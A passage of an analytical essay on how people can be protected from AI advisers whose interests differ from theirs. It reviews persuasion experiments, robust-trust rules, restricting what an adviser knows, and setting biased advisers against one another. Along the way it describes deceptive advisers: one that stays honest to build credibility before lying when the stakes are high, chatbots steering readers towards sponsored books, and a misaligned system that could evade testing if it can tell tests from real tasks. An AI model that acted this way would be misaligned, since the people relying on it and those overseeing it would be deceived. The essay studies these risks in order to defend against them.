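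Nayebi also proves a lower bound on the work required by methods that rely on sampling. Suppose a person and an AI system have the same beliefs about almost everything but differ about a state that comes up once in a million cases. They will need about a million samples before they are likely to encounter it. If that state is dangerous, a person who compares views with the system on typical cases will probably find that they agree, and will not discover their disagreement about the dangerous state.

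## What do experiments with people and language models show?

Most experiments on AI advice measure *persuasion*, meaning how much people's opinions or choices change after a conversation. Persuasion alone isn't evidence of harm, because good evidence also changes a rational receiver's mind, as a fully accurate investigation would change the judge's.

To show whether advice did harm, an experiment has to compare similar people with and without the adviser, on decisions that can be right or wrong. Few experiments do this. Others test one of the assumptions behind the no-loss guarantee, which are that the receiver has the right prior, knows how the sender chooses its messages, and reasons correctly.

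### People advising people

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had people play a version of the Crawford–Sobel game in a laboratory. Senders conveyed less as their bias grew, as the theory predicts. But their messages were more truthful than in even the most informative equilibrium, and receivers trusted the messages more than they should have in equilibrium. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that laboratory studies often find such overcommunication. The extra trust need not have hurt receivers much, because the messages were also more truthful than in equilibrium. A receiver who assumed that everyone was playing the equilibrium would have discounted them too heavily.

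Trusting a sender does more harm when the sender can stay silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin gave senders a number that, like the tile supplier's certificate, they could disclose or withhold but not misstate. Senders disclosed high numbers and withheld lower ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers, so unraveling was incomplete.

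Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, varied whether senders could commit to a rule and whether they could lie. In theory, commitment should lead senders to convey more information when they can lie and less when they can't. Participants' behaviour shifted in both directions, though some senders responded too little to the power to commit. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested the receiver's reasoning in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Many people double-counted reports that shared a source, which is the mistake the client with a hostile adviser makes. Drawing their attention to the shared source greatly reduced this mistake.

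Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, gave receivers both the prior and the sender's strategy, so that any errors would come from their reasoning. They recruited 400 online workers and told them how likely a computer was to pick urn X rather than urn Y. The workers saw what share of the balls in each urn was red, and then the colour of one ball drawn from the chosen urn. They guessed which urn it was, answering 20 of these questions each and earning three cents for each correct guess.

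About half the workers had a prior of 0.4 for urn X and the rest had a prior of 0.2. Tang and Ho filled the urns so that a red ball led to the same range of correct posteriors in both groups, from 20% to 90%. For example, suppose all the balls in X are red. A red ball then makes the two urns equally likely if the prior is 0.4 and two-thirds of the balls in Y are red, or if the prior is 0.2 and a quarter of them are. Perfect Bayesians would behave identically in both groups and would switch from guessing Y to guessing X once the posterior passed 50%. But the two groups of workers responded differently to the same posterior, and the share guessing X rose gradually as the posterior increased.

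A model that combines quantal response with beliefs that stay too close to a fixed reference point predicted the guesses better. On data that Tang and Ho had held back from the fitting, its squared error was 0.051 in the low-prior group and 0.042 in the high-prior group, compared with 0.123 in each for a model of Bayesian workers. (Both models allowed for some workers who simply guessed.)

A sender that wanted these workers to guess X would do badly with the prosecutor's target, a posterior of exactly 50%. In the high-prior group, the best target was between 60% and 70%. A sender that had studied the workers would therefore give them better evidence than it would give a Bayesian, just as the prosecutor gives better evidence to a judge who makes random errors.

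### Language models in the roofer's place

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight language models as senders in the Crawford–Sobel game. Each model received a state between 0 and 1, its own bias and the payoff rule, then wrote a short message. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned what each message meant on average from past messages paired with the true states. The models produced 39,569 messages at biases from 0 to 0.12.

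On their own, the models usually reported the true figure plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The models did not divide the states into intervals. In the table, information runs from 0% (babbling) to 100% (full revelation). The averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which often broke the required format. The last two columns follow from the formulas for the roofing example.

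| Bias | Information in the best equilibrium | Information from the models | Rational receiver's loss in that equilibrium | Credulous receiver's loss if the sender adds its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

The models behaved like the level-1 roofer. A receiver who knows the bias can therefore work out the state almost exactly, and even a credulous receiver does better than a rational one would in equilibrium.

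Telling the models to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made very little difference. But some of them could do what the theory describes when they were told how many intervals the best equilibrium has. The four models built for step-by-step reasoning then stated one of the correct intervals in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues caution that the formula for the intervals is probably in the models' training data, so the models may have recalled it instead of deriving it.

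Truthfulness was also the models' best strategy in this setting, because the program had already learned to subtract their bias and vagueness would only have added errors that hurt both sides. In 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, the hint increased the sender's own loss. Hasani Balyani and colleagues concede that the results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

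A mistake in the original analysis illustrates why a receiver needs to know the sender's strategy. The first version of the program treated "Interval 7" as the number 7 and a range as its lower end, then put both on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages after the hint, but the program recovered only 17% of the information. A corrected version recovered 54% from the same messages. The researchers found the mistake by reading the messages and comparing them with the true states, which someone asking an adviser about her own roof can't do because she doesn't know the roof's true state.

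### How far AI systems move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted about a nonpolitical topic. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

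The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

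An earlier and larger set of experiments examined whether more persuasive models are less accurate. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% as accurate. The most persuasive instruction was to use facts and evidence, but it also made the models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows other changes the researchers compared, in percentage points.

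| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models pick the reply that another model predicts will persuade best | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models train on persuasive past conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B gets an instruction to invent facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

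Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. The first two rows suggest a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the instruction to invent facts didn't increase persuasion, as it should have if false claims themselves persuaded people. The receiver is still poorly protected, since false claims seem to persuade her about as well as true ones. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up.

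Even a perfect Bayesian has to give true and false claims equal weight if she can't check them. She would discount persuaders who make more false claims if she knew who they were. But the participants talked to a stranger for about 15 minutes and had no track record to consult, so they lacked the knowledge of the sender's strategy that the no-loss guarantee requires.

The 2025 experiments also suggest that people don't allow for how the adviser selects its facts. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned each model its position from a politically balanced list, and a typical version moved people 9.4 points towards its assigned position. A receiver who knew that the model would argue for any position it was given, and could find plenty of supporting facts for either side, would learn little from those facts. Over many issues, her beliefs would not move towards the assigned side on average. Opinions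 about policy are not probabilities, so this isn't a strict test of Bayesian updating. But the participants seem to have behaved like the client who buys a fund after hearing only the two facts that favour it.

AI systems that advise without trying to persuade may have less influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, a 2026 experiment, three groups of about 150 people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Before deciding, one group talked to ChatGPT-5.5, one to another person and one to nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. Groups of this size could miss a modest effect, however.

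### Are decisions worse with the adviser than without?

Unlike these political and charitable choices, quiz questions have correct answers, so they can show whether the receiver decided badly. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some people worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. A second study used DeepSeek v3, a partly different set of questions and its own group of people working alone.

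| Persuader | Accuracy alone | When it argues for the right answer | When it argues for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% |

The last column, calculated from the paper's figures, comes closest to testing the no-loss guarantee. The persuader is equally likely to argue for either answer, so its choice of side carries no information, and a rational receiver who knew this would do at least as well as she would alone. On average, quiz takers gained nothing from a human persuader and did slightly worse with either model. The shortfall with Claude is well within sampling error. The 4.6-point shortfall with DeepSeek is at least 1.8 standard errors, judging from the paper's test statistics, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

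The quiz takers didn't know the persuader's strategy, but they seem to have learned something about it. Their willingness to follow Claude towards wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their willingness to follow it towards right ones barely changed. Some of them stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. After that, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%, but this kind of learning depends on people noticing that the adviser is wrong.

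Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested an adviser with a hidden commercial goal. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, using either a search page or one of five language models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", and the shop promoted these in different ways. The last column shows what share of the books a reader named as promoted were in fact promoted, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no promotion count as zero.

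| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot shows them first and describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade without the reader noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

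The warning and labels disclosed the chatbot's bias, but the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. Unlike the homeowner, readers had no fixed exaggeration to subtract. The chatbots rarely invented facts about sponsored books. They much more often added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and readers can't work out from a label on the sponsored book what a fair description of the others would have been.

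It is less clear whether the readers ended up with worse books. Salvi and colleagues offered readers $1 instead of the book they had chosen. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions, and the researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the offer measures how much a reader *expects* to like the book, which the chatbot had just tried to increase. The manager who overestimates her projects is equally satisfied with her consultant's advice until she sees the results. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions. The readers' loss may still be small, since each chatbot search returned only the five books closest to the request. A better test would be to ask the readers later whether they enjoyed the books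 they chose.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a similar before-and-after design. Participants talk to an assistant with a hidden incentive, rate its advice, learn what the incentive was and rate the advice again. A change in the ratings would show that people feel differently about the advice once they know the incentive, but not whether the advice was bad.

### How much this says about a larger gap

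In these experiments, the AI systems wrote faster and produced more facts than the people they advised, but there is little sign that their success came from reasoning beyond the receiver's ability. Slowing the AI to human speed removed its advantage over trained debaters, but might do little against a system whose advantage lay in the quality of its arguments. Debate experiments, in which strong advisers argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, come closer to testing such a system.

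Extrapolating from model size predicts only a modest gain in persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points of persuasion, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by more than that because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. The trend may not continue, since it comes from models available by May 2025 and conversations of about nine minutes. The experiments also measured persuasion, not harm.

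The behaviour of language models in the roofing game is an even less certain guide to superhuman advisers. The models' exaggeration was easy to undo because it followed a constant rule. The more capable models could use a less transparent strategy when someone pointed it out to them, and a system that benefited from such a strategy might adopt it without a hint.

Suppose a stronger persuader in the quiz were so convincing that people followed it on every question. If it argued for the right answer half the time, their accuracy would be 50%, however much they knew. People who would have scored 70% alone would lose 20 points. On harder questions, where they could only guess, they would lose nothing on average because they would have no knowledge to override.

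The gap between a persuader's honest and deceptive results measures how much the outcome depends on which side the persuader takes. In the quiz, the gap was about 16 points for human persuaders, 26 for DeepSeek and 27 for Claude. It would be 100 for an adviser that people always followed. Quiz takers limited the damage by noticing the models' mistakes and trusting them less afterwards. But the further an adviser is ahead of the receiver, the fewer of its mistakes she is likely to notice.

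## Can a receiver be protected without understanding the adviser?

A receiver who can't catch a stronger adviser's mistakes needs a safeguard that works even if she doesn't understand its reasoning. She could ignore the adviser, judge it by its results, limit how much its reports can influence her, or consult several advisers with different aims. The no-loss guarantee assumes that she has the right prior, knows the adviser's strategy and reasons correctly. The safeguards differ in how many of these assumptions they require.

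### Ignoring the adviser

A homeowner who replaces half her roof whatever the roofer says doesn't need to know his strategy or work out what "patchy" means. She doesn't need the right prior either, because any mistakes she makes about roofs are the same ones she would have made without him. She can therefore drop all three assumptions and still be sure of the payoff she would have had alone, but she gets no benefit from anything he knows.

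Most people would rather ignore an adviser only when they need to, but then they have to know when that is. Suppose a quiz taker finds an adviser so convincing that she always follows it. She gains by listening only if it argues for the right answer more often than she would find it alone, so she needs to know something about its strategy. She may also misjudge whether following it is safe. The manager who overestimated her projects could have ignored her consultant, but by her own calculations she had nothing to lose by following him.

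The receiver must also be able to stick to her decision. The people who took the quiz with DeepSeek could have ignored it without penalty, yet on average they seem to have done slightly worse than people who worked alone. If the receiver reads each message before deciding whether to ignore it, a persuasive adviser can give her a new reason each time to make an exception, so it is safer to decide before the conversation starts.

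A more basic objection is that an AI system's message might do more than prompt the receiver to update her beliefs. It might frighten or exhaust her, change what she wants, or leave her less able to think about a question she could have answered alone. She may then be unable to do what she would have done without the message, like Skyrms's prisoner or, in a milder way, the clinician whose tests become more expensive after the advice. If so, a receiver who reads everything and resolves to disregard it is not in the same position as one who never read it.

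The models can't be used to estimate how serious this is, because in them a message is only evidence about the state. The objection also applies to the other safeguards, since with each one the receiver reads the message before she applies her rule. She avoids the problem completely only if she never sees the messages.

### Learning from results

In principle, experience can substitute for all three assumptions. People who have never heard of Bayes' rule still learn which mechanics to trust. A homeowner with records of a thousand roofs could see that when the roofer said "patchy", an average of 30% of the roof had rotted. She would then replace 30%, which is the equilibrium action, without knowing his bias or calculating any cut-points. Her records would also correct her prior.

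To learn this way, she has to see enough outcomes while the adviser keeps behaving the same way. She may need about 400 outcomes to estimate how often a particular report is right to within five percentage points. Someone who asks an AI system about a career change or a major operation will never see that many, and the company may replace the system before she sees even a few.

Even unlimited experience teaches a receiver only about what she observes. Fudenberg and Levine described this problem in 1993 as a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which everyone's beliefs fit everything they see but may be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Suppose an adviser who earns a fee for each treatment recommends treating every patient, and a doctor always agrees. She sees 60% of her patients recover and believes that only 40% would recover untreated. The true figure is 80%. Following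 the advice lowers her patients' recovery rate by 20 percentage points, but she never leaves anyone untreated, so she would have to run a trial to find this out, however many more cases she saw.

The adviser may be learning too. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) replaces the roofer with a simple reinforcement-learning program. For each state and message, the program keeps a running average of the payoff that the message has earned in that state. It mostly sends the messages with the highest averages and occasionally experiments. The receiver always knows the program's current rule and responds optimally.

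If the program and the receiver have the same interests, the program learns to be informative even when it starts by babbling. Once it happens to send a message slightly more often in one state, the receiver's response to that message moves towards that state. This raises the program's payoff from sending the message in that state, so it does so more often. With 21 possible states, Calvano and colleagues prove that any rule the program settles on gives at least 98% of the benefit of full information. In a thousand simulated runs that began with babbling, the figure was between 98% and 99.5%. It stayed below 100% partly because the receiver allows for the program's experiments and responds cautiously, which teaches the program to exaggerate.

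If the program has more than a very small bias, it never settles on a fixed strategy, and the Crawford–Sobel equilibria are all unstable. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it used the same message for several of the highest states, while the meanings of its other messages kept shifting. In each lower state, the program learned to use the message for a higher one. The message it had stopped using for the lowest state then meant almost nothing, until the program started using it for middle states and the cycle continued. At any moment the messages were still very informative, and both sides did better on average than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

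This result is encouraging about senders that learn from rewards, but it still assumes that the receiver has the right prior, reasons perfectly and always knows what the messages currently mean, even as their meanings shift. Calvano and colleagues show that their results also hold for a receiver who has to learn, provided she learns faster than the program. They conjecture that a slower receiver would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. A person who consults a much faster system is likely to learn more slowly than it does.

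An adviser that plans ahead poses a different problem, which Joel Sobel analysed in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. An enemy can tell the truth for a while to build credibility, then use it up on a lie when enough is at stake.

Suppose a client thinks her adviser is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and assumes that an enemy would give wrong answers half the time. After ten right answers, she puts the odds that it is a friend at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if an enemy would also have given ten right answers while little was at stake, those answers are not evidence either way, and the probability is still 50%. On her next decision, she gains 1 if the adviser is honest and loses 20 if it lies. She expects to gain 0.98, but on average she will lose 9.5.

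Sobel's receiver avoids this mistake because she knows how enemies behave and allows for it. So a track record can replace knowledge of the adviser's strategy only if the receiver already understands how that strategy might change with the stakes.

One remedy is to keep the adviser from knowing when the stakes are high. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, describe a proposal by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen to test an AI system many times without revealing which tasks are tests. If the system also can't remember earlier tasks, a misaligned one must either behave well throughout or eventually reveal its misalignment. This works only if the system can't distinguish tests from real tasks, which is harder to arrange the more perceptive it is, and if the tester can tell good answers from bad ones.

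### Limiting how far a report can move the receiver

A receiver who can't discover the adviser's strategy could choose a rule that works tolerably well whatever the strategy is. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out the best such rule. In their model, with a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports its belief about the state. Otherwise it is misaligned and may send any message. The receiver judges each rule by its *worst-case payoff*, which is α times her expected payoff with the honest adviser plus 1 − α times her expected payoff with the most damaging misaligned one. She uses the worst case because she isn't willing to rule out any behavior by a misaligned adviser, and she needn't believe that it is out to hurt her.

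Suppose a client has to decide what share of her savings to put into a fund. The ideal share is 1 if the fund is sound and 0 if it is unsound, and her loss is the square of the difference between the share she chooses and the ideal share. She correctly believes that the two states are equally likely. The adviser knows whether the fund is sound, and α is 0.7.

| The client's rule | Loss if the adviser is honest | Loss if it lies | Worst-case average |
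|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it and invest half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Believe it and invest all or nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Treat its reports as 70% or 30% likely to be sound | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The receiver does worse by believing the adviser than by ignoring it, even though it is honest 70% of the time, because a lie harms her so much. She does best if she treats "certainly sound" as a 70% chance of soundness and "certainly unsound" as a 30% chance. Bayes' rule would give her the same beliefs if she knew that a misaligned adviser always lied.

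Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule works in essentially this way. The receiver has a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that she accepts as reported. If the adviser reports a belief outside the region, she replaces it with the closest one inside, meaning the one whose optimal action would serve her best if the report were true. With two states, the region is an interval that contains her prior, and she replaces any report outside it with the nearer endpoint. For the client, the interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

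The receiver loses little by not knowing what a misaligned adviser would do. Dworczak and Smolin show that, when the sets of possible reports and of her own possible observations are finite, the rule guarantees her as much as she could get if she knew the most damaging strategy and responded optimally. Following the rule also takes no special willpower, because it is her best response to that strategy.

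Unlike the client's adviser, who is always certain, most advisers have degrees of confidence. In Dworczak and Smolin's main application, a doctor decides whether to order more tests, using her own examination and an AI system's reading of an X-ray. Sick and healthy patients are equally common, and testing a healthy patient is as bad as failing to test a sick one. An honest system reports every probability of sickness from 0 to 1 equally often, and the doctor's examination is as informative as the honest system's report.

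At an alignment probability of 0.7, the formula gives a trust region from about 0.39 to 0.61. Out of 1,000 patients, the honest system reports a probability above 0.61 for 274, who are 80% likely to be sick on average. A misaligned system also sends a high report whenever it estimates that the patient is probably healthy, which adds 150 patients who are only 25% likely to be sick. About 61% of the combined group are sick, so the upper end of the trust region is the highest probability the doctor should believe after any high report.

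If the system reports 95%, the doctor therefore acts as if it had reported 61%. She orders tests unless her own examination alone would put the probability of sickness below 39%. If she had accepted the report at face value, she would have refused only if her examination alone put the probability below 5%. The table shows how the range of examination results for which she follows the report grows with the alignment probability.

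| Alignment probability | Trust region if an honest adviser is always certain | Trust region if its reports are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 only | 0.50 only |
| 0.6 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

The region of reports the doctor should accept is narrower when honest reports are spread evenly, because an honest adviser then rarely makes extreme reports, while a misaligned one has an incentive to make them. The region also shifts with the stakes. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering a needless test, the doctor should accept higher reports than before and be more sceptical of low ones.

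### When a partly trusted adviser is worth consulting

With two states, the receiver should ignore the adviser if α is at most one half. A misaligned adviser can then send enough false reports to cancel out the true ones, so she learns nothing from any report. If α is above one half, she always gains from the adviser's reports when even a little information is useful to her, as it is to the doctor.

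More states can make the threshold much lower. Suppose an engineer knows that one of ten equally suspect components has failed. Her adviser knows which one, but has only a 0.2 probability of being aligned. If she first checks the component it names, she will be right at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% if she guesses. A misaligned adviser can't make the reports useless, because it has to spread its lies over nine wrong components. If it concentrated them on one, she would learn to discount that answer. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold is never below one over the number of states, and that it can be that low if the adviser's possible reports are varied enough.

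However, having many states doesn't help if the receiver has only two actions and no information of her own. The best rule is then nearly always to trust every report or none, and the threshold is never below one half. For the manager whose projects are good one time in five, suppose that adopting a good project gains 1 and adopting a bad one loses 1. An aligned consultant who picks out the good projects earns her 0.2 per project on average, and a misaligned one who recommends all the bad ones loses her 0.8. She should listen only if the consultant is more than 80% likely to be aligned. She would already be right 80% of the time if she rejected every project, so a consultant who is right less often than that isn't guaranteed to help her.

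### What the robust rule still requires

The rule drops the assumption that the receiver knows how a misaligned adviser chooses its messages. She still needs to have the right prior, know α and how often an honest adviser would make each report, and then calculate the region. Dworczak and Smolin don't expect the region to have a tractable description in general when there are many states.

Errors in α can remove the protection. If the client sets her region at 0.3 to 0.7, her worst-case loss is below the 0.25 she would get by ignoring the adviser only if the true α is above 0.6. At a true α of 0.4, that loss is 0.33. If she is more trusting and sets the region at 0.1 to 0.9, the true α has to be above 0.7. It is hard to see how she could reliably estimate α for an AI system far smarter than she is, since she can't tell a friend from a patient enemy by its past behaviour. She would also have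 to know how often an honest system of that ability would be 95% sure of something.

The rule also makes an honest adviser less useful. The receiver responds the same way to a system that is rightly 99% sure a patient is sick as to one that is 61% sure. A superhuman adviser might be valuable largely because it is rightly certain where people are unsure, and the receiver ignores that certainty. Dworczak and Smolin suggest fixing the rule in advance and following up extreme reports with further tests or a second opinion, which could recover some of the lost value if the tests are independent of the adviser.

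The adviser in this model also reports only a probability, whereas a real one gives reasons, which could change how the doctor interprets her own examination. Clipping the AI's 95% to 61% won't help her if its explanation has persuaded her that she saw something she didn't.

### Giving the adviser less to work with

Fudenberg and Liang limit the adviser's influence by restricting what it knows about each case. A hospital wants to find the patients who need a risky treatment. Treating someone who needs it gains 1, treating someone who doesn't loses 1, and treating no one scores 0. The hospital knows from past data that 40% of patients need the treatment, so without advice it treats nobody.

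The hospital can tell the AI system an additional fact about each patient, such as whether they have a certain heartbeat pattern, without knowing how that fact relates to the need for treatment. The system then reports the relationship. It may lie, but the hospital will notice if the report contradicts the 40% total.

A misaligned system can pass this check and still harm the hospital. Suppose the fact divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly those who need treatment. An aligned system reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A misaligned system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment but two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the total is still correct. The hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

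The hospital can limit the damage by choosing a rarer fact. If the fact singles out slightly less than 20% of patients, a misaligned system can get only those patients treated. The hospital would treat the rest only if at least half of them needed it, but they make up more than 80% of all patients, and the hospital knows that only 40% of all patients need treatment. The table gives the average result per patient.

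| What the system can distinguish | If it is aligned | If it is misaligned | Average at a 30% chance of misalignment | Average at a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A group of just under 20% | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Groups of 40% and 60% | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

The hospital should use the larger division if the chance of misalignment is below one third, the rare fact if it is between one third and one half, and no advice if it is higher. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the rare fact is never the best option. Each additional patient the system can help is then also one it can harm, so the hospital should share as much as possible if the chance of misalignment is below one half and nothing if it is above.

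In these averages, an aligned system has a fact that predicts the need for treatment as well as possible, and a misaligned one has a fact that suits its lie. A real fact might predict nothing, and then even an aligned system couldn't help. With this approach, the hospital doesn't need to know the adviser's strategy or one part of the prior, which is how the new fact relates to the need for treatment. But it does need accurate overall rates, an estimate of the chance of misalignment, and enough reasoning ability to find the best response to a report.

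It also relies on the adviser knowing only what the hospital tells it about each patient. A much more capable system might infer the rest from details that nobody thought to remove. Restricting information also makes sense in Dworczak and Smolin's model, where the receiver would never choose to tell the adviser what she privately knows. People usually do the opposite with AI systems, because an honest one gives better answers when they tell it everything relevant.

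### Setting advisers against one another

All the safeguards so far deal with a single adviser. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* whether a user could do as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one perfectly aligned with her.

Suppose a doctor choosing between drugs A and B consults two AI systems, one built by each drug's manufacturer. The right drug gives the patient a benefit of 0.7 and the wrong one gives 0.5. Each drug is right for half of patients, and only the AI systems know which. Each system's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. Neither system is well aligned, but their biases cancel out when their payoffs are averaged. The average is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever drug the doctor prescribes.

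Suppose both systems hide which drug each patient needs, and the doctor prescribes A to everyone. The average benefit is 0.6, so A's system gets 0.9 and B's gets 0.6. If either system revealed the truth, the average benefit would rise to 0.7 and each system would get 0.85 on average. That is worse for A's system but better for B's, so B's would reveal the truth, and hiding it can't be an equilibrium.

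The general condition is that the user's payoff lies close to the *convex hull* of the advisers' payoffs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Let U_i be the payoff of adviser i, with all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. For some nonnegative weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1 and some constant c, the sum w₁U₁ + … + w_kU_k + c must be within ε of the user's payoff for every action and every state. The user doesn't need to know the weights.

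The proof generalises the drug example. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to the rule that is best for the user. The weighted average of the advisers' payoffs is therefore at least as high in equilibrium as after such a switch. This average tracks the user's payoff to within ε in both situations, so her equilibrium payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. The argument requires the outcome to be the same whichever adviser switches, which is true if each adviser alone could tell her enough to identify her best action.

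Competition doesn't remove a bias that the advisers share. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which neither manufacturer wants. The average of the two payoffs then favours prescribing something by 0.15, so the smallest possible ε is 0.075 and the doctor may fall short by 0.15. Both systems might conceal that a patient would be slightly better off without any drug. When ε is zero, advisers with positive weights can't all gain by colluding against the user, because any loss to her lowers the average of their payoffs. When they share a bias, they may all gain. AI systems trained on similar data, or trained to keep users engaged, could easily share one.

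Collina and colleagues tested how well weighted averages of different AI systems' judgements match a target. They made 100 versions of a language model by rewording a prompt, then had them score 1,000 ethical scenarios and a set of films. The target scores came from another language-model prompt for the scenarios and from people for the films. The best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single version for the scenarios and about 71% lower for the films. A simple average did poorly, and for the films it was worse than the best single version.

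These results show that a mixture can come closer to a person's values than any of its parts, but not that it comes close enough. The theorem requires a small error for every action in every state, but the tests measured only the average error over a dataset, so a mixture could fit ordinary cases well and still be badly wrong about a rare case that matters most.

Competition also keeps all three assumptions about the receiver: the user shares a correct prior with the advisers, observes the rule each has committed to, and responds to all of them optimally. Competition addresses the advisers' bias, not the user's limitations. One version of the result slightly relaxes the requirement on her reasoning. In that version, she honestly reports her current estimates and then chooses by quantal response, but she must still update correctly, and her information and the advisers' must overlap in a particular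 way. The printed bound is also very loose. Even with two actions and a perfect mixture of advisers, it guarantees a loss below 0.2 only after more than 10²⁴ rounds of conversation.

In a third version, which is closer to what people do, the user evaluates each adviser and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. Collina and colleagues prove the same 2ε bound without assuming that any adviser could reveal her best action. The bound holds because the advisers compete to be chosen, and she would choose one that offered her the best possible rule. But she has to measure how much each adviser would benefit her, which requires the same observed outcomes as any other learning. The model also assumes that the advisers can't change their rules after she chooses, so it excludes a hostile adviser that behaves well only until it is chosen.

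In every version, an adviser benefits from honesty because the user recognises it. B's system gains by revealing the right drug only if the doctor knows that its new rule is truthful and acts on what it tells her. If she can't tell its sound explanation from the false one that A's system offers in reply, she might go on prescribing A, and B's system would gain nothing by being honest. Debate is meant to help by having each adviser expose the other's errors, but whether it does depends on how well a weak judge can check a strong adviser's claims.

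## Can a weak receiver check a strong adviser's claims?

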